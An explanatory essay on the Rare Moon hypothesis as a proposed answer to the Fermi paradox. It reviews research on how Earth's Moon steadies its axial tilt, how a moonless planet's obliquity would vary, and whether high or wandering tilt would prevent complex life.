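# The Rare Moon Hypothesis as an Answer to the Fermi Paradox

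## What does the Rare Moon hypothesis claim, and where did it come from?

The Rare Moon hypothesis is a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the expectation that many civilisations exist and the absence of any sign of them. Earth has an unusually large moon. According to the hypothesis, the moon's gravity keeps the tilt of Earth's axis nearly constant, and animals and plants can evolve only under a steady tilt. If few planets have a moon large enough to steady their tilt, then most worlds that look suitable for life never develop anything more complex than microbes, and there are few civilisations, or none, to detect.

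The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked over lunch in 1950, "Where is everybody?" In *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens*, a survey of proposed answers, Webb cites an estimate of as many as 100 billion habitable, Earth-like planets in the Galaxy, though he thinks it may be optimistic. The Galaxy is so old that civilisations on those planets could easily be millions of years ahead of ours, with ample time to send signals, probes or settlers. Yet astronomers have found no trace of any. In some proposed answers, aliens exist but hide, stay at home or broadcast in ways we miss. The Rare Moon hypothesis is one of those in which they do not exist, because something prevents habitable planets from producing civilisations.

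### Tilt, seasons and an oversized moon

Obliquity, or axial tilt, is the angle between a planet's spin axis and the perpendicular to its orbit. Earth's is about 23.4°, and without this tilt Earth would have almost no seasons. The axis points in almost the same direction throughout the year, so the northern hemisphere leans towards the Sun in June and away from it in December. The hemisphere that leans towards the Sun has summer because its days are longer and its midday Sun is higher.

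The tilt also sets the latitude of the polar circles, beyond which the Sun stays up, or stays down, for more than a day at a time. That latitude is 90° minus the tilt, or 66.6° on Earth today. At a tilt of 85°, the polar circles would be 5° from the equator, so nearly everywhere would have a polar summer and a polar winter. This is roughly the case on Uranus, which is tilted at 98°.

Earth's obliquity varies only slightly. Laskar (1993), in *The Moon and the Origin of Life on Earth*, gave the range over a million years as 1.3° either side of a mean of 23.3°. Even this small variation changes summer sunlight at 65° north by nearly 20 percent. Summer sunlight at high latitudes determines how much of the winter's ice melts, and most climate scientists accept that such changes helped to pace the ice ages. Much of the hypothesis's intuitive appeal comes from the thought that if a degree or so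 can help to bring on an ice age, a swing of tens of degrees would be ruinous. This intuition is weaker than it seems, because life survived the ice ages, and Laskar noted that they did no permanent damage to the conditions for life.

The Moon has 1/81 of Earth's mass, and no other rocky planet in the solar system has a moon so large relative to itself. Mercury and Venus have no moons. Mars has two, Phobos and Deimos, which Webb calls "merely boulders". Four moons of the outer planets (Ganymede, Callisto, Io and Titan) are heavier than ours, but they orbit giant planets. Titan, for example, has only about 1/4,200 of Saturn's mass. Most planetary scientists think that our Moon formed from the debris of a giant impact on the young Earth. If so, it is the product of an accident, and such moons may be uncommon.

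### The argument in four claims

Spelled out, the hypothesis is a chain:

1. Without a large moon, the tilt of an Earth-like planet would vary widely.
2. Such variation prevents complex life, meaning animals and plants as distinct from microbes.
3. Large moons are rare.
4. They are rare enough to account for the silence.

All four are needed. If tilts stay fairly steady without a large moon, or if animals can cope with a wandering tilt, then moonless planets can produce civilisations too, and a scarcity of large moons doesn't explain the silence. If large moons are common, the need for one rules out few planets. Even if they are quite rare, a galaxy with billions of otherwise suitable planets could still have thousands of civilisations, and the silence would need some other explanation.

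A little algebra shows how the claims depend on each other. Suppose the Galaxy would hold $N_0$ civilisations if every otherwise suitable planet had a large moon. Let $f$ be the fraction of those planets that really have one, and let $q$ be the chance that a planet without a large moon produces a civilisation, relative to the chance for a planet with one. The expected number of civilisations is then

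$$N = N_0\,[\,f + (1-f)\,q\,].$$

The claims about tilt and life amount to saying that $q$ is close to zero. The claim of rarity is that $f$ is small, and the last claim is that $N_0 f$ is small enough for us to have noticed nobody. If, to use invented figures, $N_0$ is a million civilisations and one planet in a thousand has a large moon, then 1,000 civilisations remain when $q$ is exactly zero. When $q$ is just 1 percent, about 11,000 remain, and ten in every eleven of them live on planets without a large moon. The hypothesis therefore needs $q$ to be no larger than about $f$. Otherwise, most civilisations would live on moonless planets, even if those planets were worse homes for animals.

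Benn (2001), an astronomer on La Palma, derived a closely related condition in *The moon and the origin of life* by considering when an unlikely feature of our surroundings should surprise us. He argued that it should not if the feature's prior probability exceeds the ratio of the chance of intelligent life without it to the chance with it, or $f > q$ in the notation above. When this holds, most observers have a large moon in their sky, even if such moons are rare across the Galaxy. This is an example of observer selection, because observers can find themselves only where conditions allow them to exist. We therefore can't infer from our own Moon that large moons are common. Benn added that all the quantities in his inequality are unknown.

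### Laskar's essay of April 1993

Astronomers suspected a link between the Moon and life more than a decade before the calculations that made the idea famous. According to Benn's review, R. N. Butler made a general suggestion of this kind in 1980. The same year, Donald Goldsmith and Tobias Owen wrote in *The Search for Life in the Universe* that a large moon would benefit life by steadying a planet's obliquity and therefore its climate. Gerrit Verschuur made the same point in 1989.

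On 18 February 1993, *Nature* published two papers by Jacques Laskar and Philippe Robutel of the Bureau des Longitudes in Paris, one of them co-written with Frédéric Joutel. They calculated that the tilt of a moonless Earth could vary chaotically between nearly 0° and about 85°. Although nobody had yet confirmed a planet around another Sun-like star, the *Los Angeles Times* reported the same day, in *Researchers Trace Earth's Stability to Moon's Influence*, that the scientists thought moons might be a key to finding life elsewhere, "if astronomers can just find those planets in the first place".

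Laskar developed the argument that April in an essay for *Pour la Science*, the French edition of *Scientific American*. He criticized the reasoning behind SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. NASA had begun a large SETI programme on 12 October 1992, with plans to listen to some 800 Sun-like stars within 80 light years for about 20 hours each. Laskar wrote that any such project rests on the principle that our situation is not extraordinary and must recur many times in the Galaxy. He pointed out that almost all estimates of the chances of life assumed that a planet neither too close to its star nor too far from it may develop life as we know it.

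He thought the evolution of life on Earth probably depended on both the right distance and an unlikely event, the acquisition of a moon massive enough to keep the pattern of sunlight steady over the ages. He allowed that a planet might get a stable climate in some other way, but thought such cases were also uncommon. He concluded that the estimated probability of planets with climates as stable as ours should fall "by several orders of magnitude" (to a thousandth or less), and that the probability of NASA's search succeeding should fall with it.

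That is a very large correction, and the support for it was uneven. Laskar and his colleagues had computed the behaviour of the tilt in detail, but he inferred its effect on life. He acknowledged that nobody had yet simulated the climate of an Earth tipped on its side, and that scientists poorly understood how large changes of tilt affect a planet's surface. He based the rarity of moons only on his impression that the leading theories of the Moon's origin required an improbable event. The essay includes no calculation of the "several orders of magnitude". He was also writing about the prospects of a search that had just begun, and did not offer the Moon as an explanation for a silence already observed. Still, the essay contains three of the four claims, and the fourth follows easily for anyone who already finds the silence puzzling.

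The essay also contains an early use of observer selection. A violent collision was already the favoured explanation of the Moon's origin, but its low probability was hard to reconcile with the "principle of mediocrity", the expectation that what we observe should be ordinary. Laskar replied that if our existence depends on the Moon, an improbable origin for it is acceptable, because we could not have found ourselves on one of the many planets where no such moon formed.

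### *Rare Earth* and the Moon's share in it

The idea reached a wide public as part of the broader thesis of *Rare Earth* (Ward and Brownlee, 2000), that microbes may be common in the universe while complex life is very rare. In the book's tenth chapter, *The Moon, Jupiter, and Life on Earth*, the palaeontologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee took up the 1993 result on the Moon's stabilising effect. They argued that without the Moon, Earth's obliquity would vary hugely and chaotically over millions of years, causing climate swings too drastic for complex life to emerge.

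Ward and Brownlee suggested that the Moon helped life in other ways too. According to an article on the Moon and life in The Conversation, they suggested that the weaker tides of a moonless Earth, raised by the Sun alone, might have held life back. Ramirez (2020), in *A 20th Anniversary Review of Ward and Brownlee's 'Rare Earth'*, says they also thought plate tectonics was rare because it needed a lucky Moon-forming impact to get started. Spradley, in an article on the Moon's origin, counts four or five reasons in the book why life needed the Moon. The Rare Moon hypothesis keeps only the one about tilt. The others could be true even if tilt doesn't matter.

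Ramirez, a planetary scientist, calls the Moon a key issue in Ward and Brownlee's book, and *Earth's Moon May Not Be Critical to Life*, an article on Space.com, describes the Moon-forming collision as one of the "central tenets" of the Rare Earth hypothesis. Ward and Brownlee also required a planet like Jupiter to deflect comets, a star of suitable mass and composition, a favourable region of the Galaxy, the right amount of water, and surface temperatures between 0 and 50 °C. They argued that only 5 or 6 percent of stars had planets, but astronomers now believe that nearly all do. Ramirez thinks the argument about the Moon's effect on Earth's tilt is probably still valid, while the article in The Conversation concludes that it has failed under scrutiny.

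Large moons can be much more common under *Rare Earth* than under the Rare Moon hypothesis, because *Rare Earth* combines the Moon with other conditions for complex life. Suppose complex life depends on ten independent conditions, including a large moon, and one planet in ten meets each of them. Only one planet in ten billion then meets them all, so 100 billion planets yield about ten that do. If the Moon alone is to explain why we see no other civilizations, large moons must be rare enough to account for the whole reduction.

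### Webb's entry and the names of the hypothesis

The physicist Webb gives the plainest presentation of the Moon as an answer to Fermi's question. His book covered fifty solutions to the paradox in its 2002 edition and seventy-five in its 2015 edition, where Solution 63 is titled "The Moon is Unique". Webb asks how our Moon is unusual, how often other planets would acquire one like it, and why life might need it.

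He finds the first of these easy, since Earth and Moon are practically a double planet. On the second, he suggests that the giant impact had to come at the right stage of Earth's growth. Most of the debris would have escaped into space if the impact had come much earlier, and Earth's stronger gravity would have held too much of it down if it had come much later. He writes that perhaps one Earth-like planet in ten ends up with such a moon, or perhaps one in a million, and adds, "We have no idea". On the third, he mentions tides and volcanic activity but thinks the Moon's most important effect is to steady Earth's tilt. He finds it hard to see how advanced land animals could have prospered if that tilt had wandered as Mars's does.

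Webb is sympathetic to the hypothesis but doesn't commit to it. He concedes that nobody knows whether complex life needs a large moon, and that our view is biased by the one example we have, but he writes, "Perhaps the uniqueness of our satellite explains why we are alone." In his own solution at the end of the book, he concludes that we are alone, mainly because he sees no evolutionary drive towards intelligence of our kind. He includes the lack of a large moon there in a list of things that might go wrong on other planets.

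Later writers continued to use the idea. The astrophysicist John Gribbin included it in *The Reason Why*, a book on the scarcity of civilisations. According to Times Higher Education's review of the book, Earth-like planets may be everywhere, but few have the large moon thought necessary for evolution to get from microbes to builders of technology. David Waltham, a geophysicist at Royal Holloway, University of London, made the Moon central to *Lucky Planet*, and Matt Ridley, in a newspaper column, credited that book with changing his mind about Fermi's question. Waltham's case is unusual because he doubts the standard account of the tilt and suspects that a large moon helped instead by making ice ages milder and less frequent.

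Neither Laskar's essay nor Webb's entry names the argument. Waltham calls it the "large-moon hypothesis", which describes the claim that complex life needs a large moon but does not indicate how many planets have one. The name "Rare Moon" is modeled on "Rare Earth" and emphasizes that such moons are rare, which must be true for the argument to answer the Fermi paradox.

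## How does the Moon steady Earth's tilt, and what would happen without it?

The Moon steadies Earth's tilt by making the axis circle faster. This keeps the circling from matching the pace of slow changes in Earth's orbit, which would otherwise build up into large swings of tilt. Whether a moonless planet's tilt varies widely therefore depends on how fast its axis circles compared with how fast its orbit changes orientation.

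### Two slow motions

Earth's rotation makes it bulge, so its radius is about 21 km greater at the equator than at the poles. Because Earth's axis is tilted, the Sun and Moon are usually above or below the plane of the bulge. They pull harder on the near side of the bulge than on the far side, and this difference creates a torque that would pull the axis upright if Earth weren't spinning. Because Earth is spinning, its axis instead moves sideways, like a gyroscope's. This motion, called precession, makes the axis trace a cone around the perpendicular to Earth's orbit about once every 26,000 years, while the tilt stays the same.

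The torque from each body is proportional to its mass divided by the cube of its distance. The Sun is 27 million times as heavy as the Moon but about 390 times as far away, so the Moon's torque is a little over twice the Sun's. Precession runs at the rate $\alpha\cos\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the obliquity and $\alpha$ is the precession constant. Néron de Surgy and Laskar (1997), in *On the long term evolution of the spin of the Earth*, derive a formula for $\alpha$ which, without small corrections for the shapes and inclinations of the orbits, is

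$$\alpha = \frac{3G}{2\omega}\left[\frac{m_\odot}{a_\odot^3}+\frac{m_M}{a_M^3}\right]E_d.$$

Here $G$ is the gravitational constant, $\omega$ is Earth's spin rate, $m$ and $a$ are the masses and distances of the Sun and Moon, and $E_d$ measures how flattened Earth is. Earth's $\alpha$ is now about 54.9 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The Moon contributes 37.5 of these and the Sun 17.4. Flattening grows with the square of the spin rate, so $\alpha$ is proportional to the spin rate, and a planet that spins faster precesses faster.

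If Earth were the Sun's only planet, its axis would precess at the same tilt forever. But the tilt depends on the orientation of both the axis and the orbit, and the other planets keep moving the orbit. They tip its plane by a few degrees and turn it around about once every 68,000 years. If the axis stayed fixed among the stars, half a turn of an orbit inclined by $i$ degrees would change the tilt by $2i$ (Vervoort, Horner and colleagues, 2022, *System Architecture and Planetary Obliquity*).

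Earth's axis circles once every 25,700 years, more than two and a half times as fast as the plane of Earth's orbit, which turns once every 68,000 years. The turning orbit therefore increases the tilt for part of each cycle and decreases it for the rest. These changes nearly cancel, so the tilt oscillates only between 22.1° and 24.5°. The oscillation's period follows from the difference between the two rates: 1/25,700 − 1/68,000 ≈ 1/41,000, or one cycle in 41,000 years.

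### When the rates match

If the axis circled at the same rate as the orbit turned, the push would always come at the same point of the circle and small changes in tilt would add up, an effect called resonance. The effect is self-limiting because a change in tilt also changes $\cos\varepsilon$, so the rates no longer match. A single resonance produces a large but regular swing in tilt.

But the turning of Earth's orbit is a sum of several motions, each with its own secular frequency. When two resonances have overlapping ranges, the tilt can move from one to the other, and tiny differences in the starting point determine where it goes next. The combined range of tilts is a chaotic zone.

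Setting $\alpha\cos\varepsilon$ equal to each main frequency gives the tilts at which Earth would be in resonance. For a moonless Earth, *On the Spin-Axis Dynamics of a Moonless Earth* (Li and Batygin, 2014) uses $\alpha$ = 0.0001 radians (about 20.6 arcseconds) a year. This is slightly more than the Sun's present contribution to $\alpha$ and would correspond to a day of about 20 hours.

| Secular frequency (arcseconds a year) | Matching tilt with the Moon (α = 54.9) | Matching tilt for a moonless Earth (α = 20.6) |
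|---|---|---|
| 26.33 | 61° | none |
| 18.85 | 70° | 24° |
| 17.75 | 71° | 31° |
| 7.08 | 83° | 70° |
| 5.62 | 84° | 74° |

With the Moon, Earth's precession rate matches one of the main frequencies only at tilts above 60°, far from the present 23.4°. Without the Moon, the rate at 23.4° would be 18.9 arcseconds a year, almost exactly one of those frequencies, so Earth's present tilt would be about as bad a starting point as any.

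The resonances at 24° and 31° also overlap heavily. Their centres are 0.05 apart in $\cos\varepsilon$, while Li and Batygin's estimate of their strength implies a half-width of about 0.12 for each. The two resonances above 65° overlap as well.

The table also shows that the Moon steadies Earth's tilt only if the tilt is already moderate. Even with the Moon, an Earth tilted at 70° would be in a chaotic zone.

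### The map of 1993

Laskar, Joutel and Robutel calculated how far these zones extend in *Stabilization of the Earth's obliquity by the Moon*, one of the two *Nature* papers of February 1993. They computed 18 million years of precession for starting tilts from 0° to 170°, in 0.1° steps, and recorded the lowest tilt, highest tilt and average precession rate for each run. If the motion is regular, this rate changes smoothly from one starting tilt to the next. Irregular jumps in the rate indicate chaotic motion, and nothing prevents the tilt from wandering across the range where they occur.

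With the Moon in the model, the motion of Earth's axis was regular at tilts from 0° to about 60° and chaotic between 60° and 90°. Removing the Moon extended the chaotic zone down almost to 0°, which is where the often-quoted range of 0° to 85° comes from.

Their paper was partly a reply to W. R. Ward, who had argued in 1982 that a faster spin would largely offset the loss of the Moon's steadying effect. Ward expected the tilt of a moonless Earth spinning at today's rate to swing by about 10° either side of its mean. But the Moon's tides have slowed Earth's spin, so an Earth that never had a Moon would spin faster and bulge more. The Sun would then exert a stronger torque on it, which Ward thought could shrink the swings to their present size.

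Laskar and his colleagues accepted the mechanism but found that it needs a day shorter than 8 hours. The proportionality between $\alpha$ and spin gives much the same figure, since raising $\alpha$ from 17.4 to 54.9 arcseconds would require Earth to spin 3.2 times as fast, with a day of 7.6 hours. They also tried two smaller increases in spin. At 1.22 times the present rate, for which there is geological evidence from 2.5 billion years ago, the tilt could start small and exceed 50° within a few million years. At 1.6 times the present rate (a 15-hour day), the tilt of a planet that started upright varied by only about 10°, but a tilt that started at 4° could enter the chaotic zone and vary by more than 30°.

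Laskar and Robutel covered a wider range of spins in the companion paper, *The chaotic obliquity of the planets*, and found large-scale chaos in a moonless Earth's tilt for any day length between about 12 and 48 hours. Ward's objection therefore holds only if a moonless Earth would have kept a very short day. Laskar and Robutel called the primordial spin rate controversial, and it is hard to see how anyone could determine it for an Earth that never had the impact thought to have made the Moon.

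*The Dependence of Earth Milankovitch Cycles on Martian Mass* (2025) applies the 1993 equations to 22 simulations of the solar system, each 100 million years long.

### Nineteen years later, a much calmer planet

The figure of 85° came from the lack of any barrier on the map, and 18 million years is too short to show how often a planet's tilt would cross the whole range. In *Obliquity variations of a moonless Earth*, Lissauer, Barnes and Chambers (2012) simulated the spin and orbit of moonless Earths step by step, from various starting conditions, for up to 4 billion years.

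Over 100,000 years, the simulated tilt varied much more than the real Earth's, but over hundreds of millions of years it typically stayed within a range of 20–25°. In the 100-million-year runs it never reached 40°, according to Live Science's *Alien Planets May Not Need Big Moons to Support Life*. Excluding runs in which the planets' orbits behaved unusually, no run covered more than 65 percent of the range that the 1993 map allows. Lissauer and his colleagues concluded that an Earth-like planet doesn't seem to need a large moon to steady its tilt over the timescales that matter for advanced life.

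Moonless Earths with days shorter than 12 hours varied much less in tilt than slower-spinning ones, so Ward's argument was partly right even for spins too slow for full compensation. Planets that rotated backwards were also steadier. Their tilt exceeds 90°, so $\cos\varepsilon$ is negative and the axis precesses in the opposite direction to the main motions of the orbit, which prevents it from resonating with them.

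### How fast the tilt can travel

Li and Batygin explained how both results could be right. They kept only the four frequencies that matter most for a moonless Earth and calculated how quickly the tilt diffuses, or wanders in effectively random steps. They found two strongly chaotic zones, one from 0° to 45°, where the resonances at 24° and 31° overlap, and another from 65° to 85°, where those at 70° and 74° overlap. A weakly chaotic bridge from 45° to 65° connects the two zones.

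No main frequency matches the precession rate on the bridge. The resonances there are weaker and occur near tilts of 51°, 54° and 56°, where the sum of two frequencies equals twice the precession rate.

For a random walk, the time needed to cross a zone is roughly the square of its width divided by the diffusion coefficient $D$:

$$t \sim \frac{(\Delta\cos\varepsilon)^2}{D}.$$

In the two strongly chaotic zones, $D$ is about 10⁻⁸ per year, and the tilt needs about 10 million years to cross either one. The bridge is 0.28 wide in $\cos\varepsilon$ and $D$ there is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per year, so the crossing takes about 0.28² / (5 × 10⁻¹¹) years, or roughly 2 billion.

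The later work showed how long a moonless Earth would take to reach the tilts that the 1993 map had shown to be possible. Laskar and his co-authors had already warned that the drift to the highest tilts might be slow. Néron de Surgy and Laskar also described two "boxes" of strong chaos that the tilt could not easily pass between. The more dramatic accounts, in which the planet rolls freely between upright and sideways, give the range of tilts but omit the time needed to cross it.

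The fit isn't perfect. Laskar and colleagues reported that small starting tilts could grow past 50° within a few million years, which is more than Li and Batygin's lower zone would suggest and more than anything in the 100-million-year runs of 2012. Li and Batygin also treated the turning of Earth's orbit as strictly periodic, although it is slightly chaotic. They checked their estimates against simulations with the full set of frequencies, and the crossing times agreed. Chen, Li and Tao (2021), in *GRIT*, tested a new program for simulating rotating bodies by modelling a moonless Earth from three different starting tilts, and it reproduced the results of the older equations.

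So the first claim of the Rare Moon hypothesis holds only in a weakened form. A moonless Earth's tilt would typically range over 20–25°, about ten times the real Earth's range, and could cross that range in some 10 million years. A shift to 80° during the roughly 600 million years that animals have existed is possible but unlikely for a planet that begins at a moderate tilt. It is much harder to rule out over Earth's 4.5-billion-year history. The 2-billion-year crossing time is only a rough average, and Li and Batygin thought that longer simulations would probably show the tilt making that crossing.

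### Other planets, other rates

These numbers are all for Earth, and they would differ in other planetary systems. $\alpha$ depends on the star's mass and distance and on the planet's spin, and the secular frequencies depend on the neighbouring planets.

Venus is a useful test because it has no moon and probably lay in the Sun's habitable zone when the Sun was fainter. *Obliquity Variability of a Potentially Habitable Early Venus* (Barnes, Quarles and colleagues, 2016) simulated the planet's tilt for a billion years into the past and future, with days of 4 to 36 hours instead of its present very slow rotation. Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, so the Sun alone makes its axis precess about twice as fast as a moonless Earth's. This faster precession steadies Venus's tilt in much the same way that the Moon steadies Earth's. Simulated planets that started at low tilts were about as steady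 as the real Earth, and with a 20-hour day, the tilt was chaotic only between about 60° and 90°.

Laskar and Robutel had found the opposite in 1993, reporting chaotic tilts from 0° to nearly 90° for a Venus with a 20-hour day. The disagreement is mostly about the planet's shape. They used an $\alpha$ of about 20 arcseconds a year for that spin, while Barnes and his colleagues calculated 57 from a more detailed treatment of the flattening. If the later value is right, a rocky planet somewhat nearer its star than Earth can keep a steady tilt without a moon.

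Mars, the usual example of what happens to a planet without a large moon, is a poor guide to moonless planets in general. Laskar and Robutel found that its tilt can range from 0° to about 60°, but Mars is also farther from the Sun than Earth, and its precession constant is only about 8 arcseconds a year, close to several secular frequencies.

Neighbouring planets affect how much a planet's tilt varies, even if it has a large moon. Vervoort and colleagues simulated nearly 160,000 versions of the solar system in which Jupiter's orbit had a different size or shape. About three quarters became unstable. For the rest, they calculated the tilt of an Earth with its Moon, and in most cases the size of the swings followed directly from how far the planets tipped Earth's orbit. Moving Jupiter inwards made the swings larger and slower. A planet whose orbit hardly tips is unlikely to have large swings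 in tilt even without a moon, and a large moon can't guarantee a steady tilt if neighbouring planets strongly disturb the orbit.

In some systems a large moon makes a planet's tilt less stable. Quarles, Li and Lissauer (2019), in *Obliquity Evolution of Circumstellar Planets in Sun-like Stellar Binaries*, simulated copies of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars around Alpha Centauri B, one of the two Sun-like stars in the nearest star system. The copy of Earth has to orbit closer in than ours because the star is dimmer, so even without a moon its $\alpha$ is about 46 arcseconds a year, and its tilt varies by about 10°. A moon like ours raises $\alpha$ to 84, which brings the axis into step with motions of the orbit at 58 and 92 arcseconds a year, and the swings grow to 30–50°. Around the brighter star, Alpha Centauri A, the tilts of the same four planets typically varied by less than 2° for most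 spins and starting tilts.

A planet's tilt stays steady, then, when its precession rate is well away from the secular frequencies. In our solar system, at our distance from the Sun, a large moon happens to provide such a rate. The simpler version of the idea is still common. For example, *The JWST Search for Earth-Luna Analogs* (2026), which describes a search for moons like ours around other planets, opens by crediting the Moon with preventing chaotic variations that would have destabilised Earth's climate.

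A migrating moon can also tip its planet over. Saillenfest and Lari (2021) showed that a moon whose orbit slowly grows or shrinks can keep its planet in resonance and drive the tilt towards 90°, and that Titan may eventually do this to Saturn. *The Coupled Tidal Evolution of the Moons and Spins of Warm Exoplanets* (2025) includes a case in which a moon spirals inwards and holds its planet at a high tilt for millions of years. That moon has 0.8 percent of its planet's mass, not far below our Moon's 1.2 percent.

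### The Moon's protection will run out

Our own Moon is migrating too, moving away by 38 mm a year while its tides slow Earth's spin. Both changes lower $\alpha$, so the matching tilts in the table slowly fall towards Earth's actual tilt. *Habitability on local, Galactic and cosmological scales* (2019), drawing on a 1996 calculation, puts the onset of chaos at a lunar distance of 66.5 Earth radii, compared with about 60 now. At the present rate, the Moon would take about a billion years to reach that distance.

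Néron de Surgy and Laskar simulated the next 5 billion years 500 times, with starting tilts that differed by as little as a hundred-millionth of a degree. With tidal friction close to its present strength, Earth entered the chaotic zone after about 1.5 billion years, and its tilt exceeded 81° in 68.4 percent of the runs. Present-day friction may be unusually strong, however, because if it had always been this strong, the Moon would have been touching Earth only 1.2 billion years ago. With friction at a third of that strength, Earth entered the zone after about 4.5 billion years, and its tilt exceeded 81° in 36.6 percent of the runs.

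Newer models cast doubt on a rise to 90°, according to *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026). In *The Climate Evolution of Earth's Distant Future and implications for eta Earth*, Way and Barnes (2026) describe two scenarios for Earth 1.9 billion years from now. In one, strong tides have lengthened the day to 46 of today's days and brought the tilt close to zero. In the other, weaker tides leave a day of 36 hours and a tilt of 27.5°. These scenarios show how much the forecast depends on tidal friction, which changes as the continents move and reshape the oceans. Two scenarios can't overturn the set of 500 runs, but a third or more of those runs also stayed below 81°.

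## Would a wandering tilt prevent complex life?

Without the Moon, Earth's tilt would typically vary over a range of 20–25°, with a small chance of passing 80° in the time that animals have existed. The hypothesis's second claim is that such changes prevent animals and plants from evolving. Three separate questions are often confused in discussions of this claim: whether a high tilt is harmful even if it never changes, whether a changing tilt does harm that a constant one would not, and how fast the tilt must change for species to be unable to move or evolve in time.

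### Where the sunlight falls

When a planet's tilt increases, each pole leans further towards the star in summer and gains sunlight, but loses none in winter because it was already dark. This gain is balanced by a loss at the equator, where the midday sun now spends less of the year high in the sky.

If sunlight has strength $S$ at the planet's distance and the orbit is a circle, the yearly averages are

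$$\bar S_{\text{pole}}=\frac{S}{\pi}\sin\varepsilon,\qquad \bar S_{\text{equator}}=\frac{S}{\pi}\left\langle\sqrt{1-\sin^2\varepsilon\,\sin^2 L}\right\rangle,$$

where $L$ is the planet's position along its orbit, measured from an equinox, and the angle brackets denote an average over the year. For Earth, $S$ is about 1,360 watts per square metre, which gives:

| Tilt | Yearly average at a pole (W/m²) | Yearly average at the equator (W/m²) |
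|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 430 |
| 23.4° | 170 | 420 |
| 54° | 350 | 350 |
| 90° | 430 | 280 |

At tilts above about 54°, a planet's poles receive more sunlight over the year than its equator, and any permanent ice is more likely to form in the tropics.

The averages don't show how extreme the seasons would be. At a tilt of 90°, the midsummer Sun is directly over the pole all day and delivers 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with about 540 at the North Pole in June today. Six months later, the same pole is in the middle of a long night. At 45° latitude, winter includes about 90 days of darkness. The equator has two warm seasons a year, at the equinoxes, and two cold ones, at the solstices, when the Sun stays on the horizon.

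### A high tilt that stays put

*Habitable Planets with High Obliquities* (Williams and Kasting, 1997) tested Laskar's suggestion with an energy-balance model, which divides a planet into latitude bands and tracks the heat each band absorbs, radiates to space and exchanges with its neighbours. At a tilt of 90°, summer temperatures rose above 47 °C over the Arctic Ocean and reached 80 °C at the South Pole. The hardiest complex organisms on Earth can tolerate up to about 57 °C. Williams and Kasting estimated that continental interiors at 45° latitude could go from below −23 °C to above 49 °C in six months.

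The position of the continents mattered about as much as the tilt. With all the land gathered around the South Pole, parts of it swung between −56 °C and 53 °C even at Earth's present tilt. With the land gathered at the equator, it never froze even at a tilt of 90°, although this required five times as much carbon dioxide as Earth then had. The model supplied the gas through the carbonate–silicate cycle, in which volcanoes emit carbon dioxide and the weathering of rock removes it. Weathering slows when the land is cold, so the gas builds up and warms the planet.

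Williams and Pollard (2003), in *Extraordinary climates of Earth-like planets*, ran 12 experiments with a three-dimensional model of the atmosphere, varying the tilt from 0° to 85° along with the geography and carbon dioxide level. At tilts of 54° or more, the largest continents at middle and high latitudes reached 80–100 °C around midsummer. Yet the global average temperature stayed within a few degrees of 14 °C, and no simulated planet froze over or lost its oceans to a runaway greenhouse. They concluded that most Earth-like planets should be hospitable to life at high tilt, but "life" here has to include microbes, because no known animal or plant could survive a summer at 80 °C.

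Spiegel, Menou and Scharf (2008), in *Habitable Climates*, found even hotter summers, above 137 °C, on a simulated large polar continent at tilts of 60° and 90°. Their energy-balance model probably exaggerates such extremes, since it also gave the continent summers above 37 °C at Earth's own tilt, while the real Antarctica stays mostly frozen. They noted that some regions would both boil and freeze every year, and that although some microbes reproduce at each extreme, they knew of none that could reproduce at both.

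The most extreme of these temperatures are on land. In the model of Spiegel and colleagues, the air over land responds to a change in sunlight within months, while the top 50 metres of ocean take more than a decade. Water therefore moderates even extreme seasons, but Williams and Kasting still found temperatures of 47 °C over the Arctic Ocean, which would kill nearly all marine animals. They thought such summers might be much cooler with extra cloud, which their model could not form. David Ferreira, Sara Seager and colleagues simulated water-covered planets at tilts of 23°, 54° and 90°. Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar exploration, reports that in these simulations an ocean only 50 metres deep absorbed enough heat in the polar summer to warm the winter.

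In more recent three-dimensional models, ocean planets are also livable but have odd climates. In *A Systematic North-South asymmetry in the Steady-state Climate*, Wu, Portegies Zwart and Dijkstra (2025) varied the tilt, spin and mass of water-covered planets. A high tilt left one hemisphere warmer and cloudier than the other, and a faster spin strengthened the contrast, while the planet's mass made no difference.

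This matters for the hypothesis because animals evolved in the sea and lived only there for much of their history. A high tilt is a poor explanation for a galaxy with only microbes, but a better one for a galaxy without *land* animals. The absence of land animals might be enough to answer Fermi's question if technology needs dry land and fire.

*Habitability in 4-D* (Adams, Colose and colleagues, 2024) reports 93 runs of a three-dimensional climate model with Earth's continents and average sunlight but many combinations of tilt, day length and orbital shape. For each run, the researchers calculated the share of land, averaged over time, that was warm and wet enough for life. The share was 57 percent with Earth's real tilt and orbit, 58 percent with a 78° tilt and a 31-hour day, and 80 percent with a 36° tilt and a 34-hour day. For planets that rotate at least once every 20 days or so, tilt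 changed the share by about a factor of two, and intermediate tilts gave the highest values.

The score mainly tests for frost and drought, so land with lethal summers can still count towards it. Even so, a factor of two is far smaller than the penalty the hypothesis needs, which is about a thousandfold if one planet in a thousand has a large moon. These climate models give no evidence of a penalty that large.

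Forests can survive long polar nights. About 50 million years ago, when the Arctic was warm, they grew there at latitudes with months of darkness every winter. This weakens Williams and Kasting's concern that 90 days of darkness at 45° could seriously challenge photosynthetic life. Heat inland is a more serious problem, but coasts, islands and much of the tropics would avoid it.

### How fast would the climate move?

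A planet's species might cope with any of these climates if they had time to adapt, so the hypothesis needs the tilt to change quickly as well as widely. *Effects of Extreme Obliquity Variations on the Habitability of Exoplanets* (Armstrong, Barnes and colleagues, 2014) uses equations in which the rate of tilt change depends on the motion of the orbit and the direction of the axis, but not on the torque that makes the axis circle. Removing the Moon would therefore let Earth's tilt keep changing in one direction for longer without raising the maximum rate at which it changes. The usual picture of a planet "wobbling" without its moon is misleading in this respect.

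Earth's tilt is currently falling by about 1° every 7,700 years. Each degree shifts the polar circles by 111 km, so they move about 14 metres a year, and life has survived shifts at this rate throughout the ice ages. A moonless Earth's slow drift of 25° in 10 million years would move them less than 30 centimetres a year on average. Trees spread north by roughly 100 metres a year when the last ice age ended. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so evolution would have time to replace most species several times during such a drift.

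The carbonate–silicate thermostat could also keep up with a chaotic drift over 10 million years, because it adjusts in about half a million, according to Williams and Kasting. But it can't keep up with swings that take tens of thousands of years, and a moonless Earth would have larger swings of this kind than the real Earth does.

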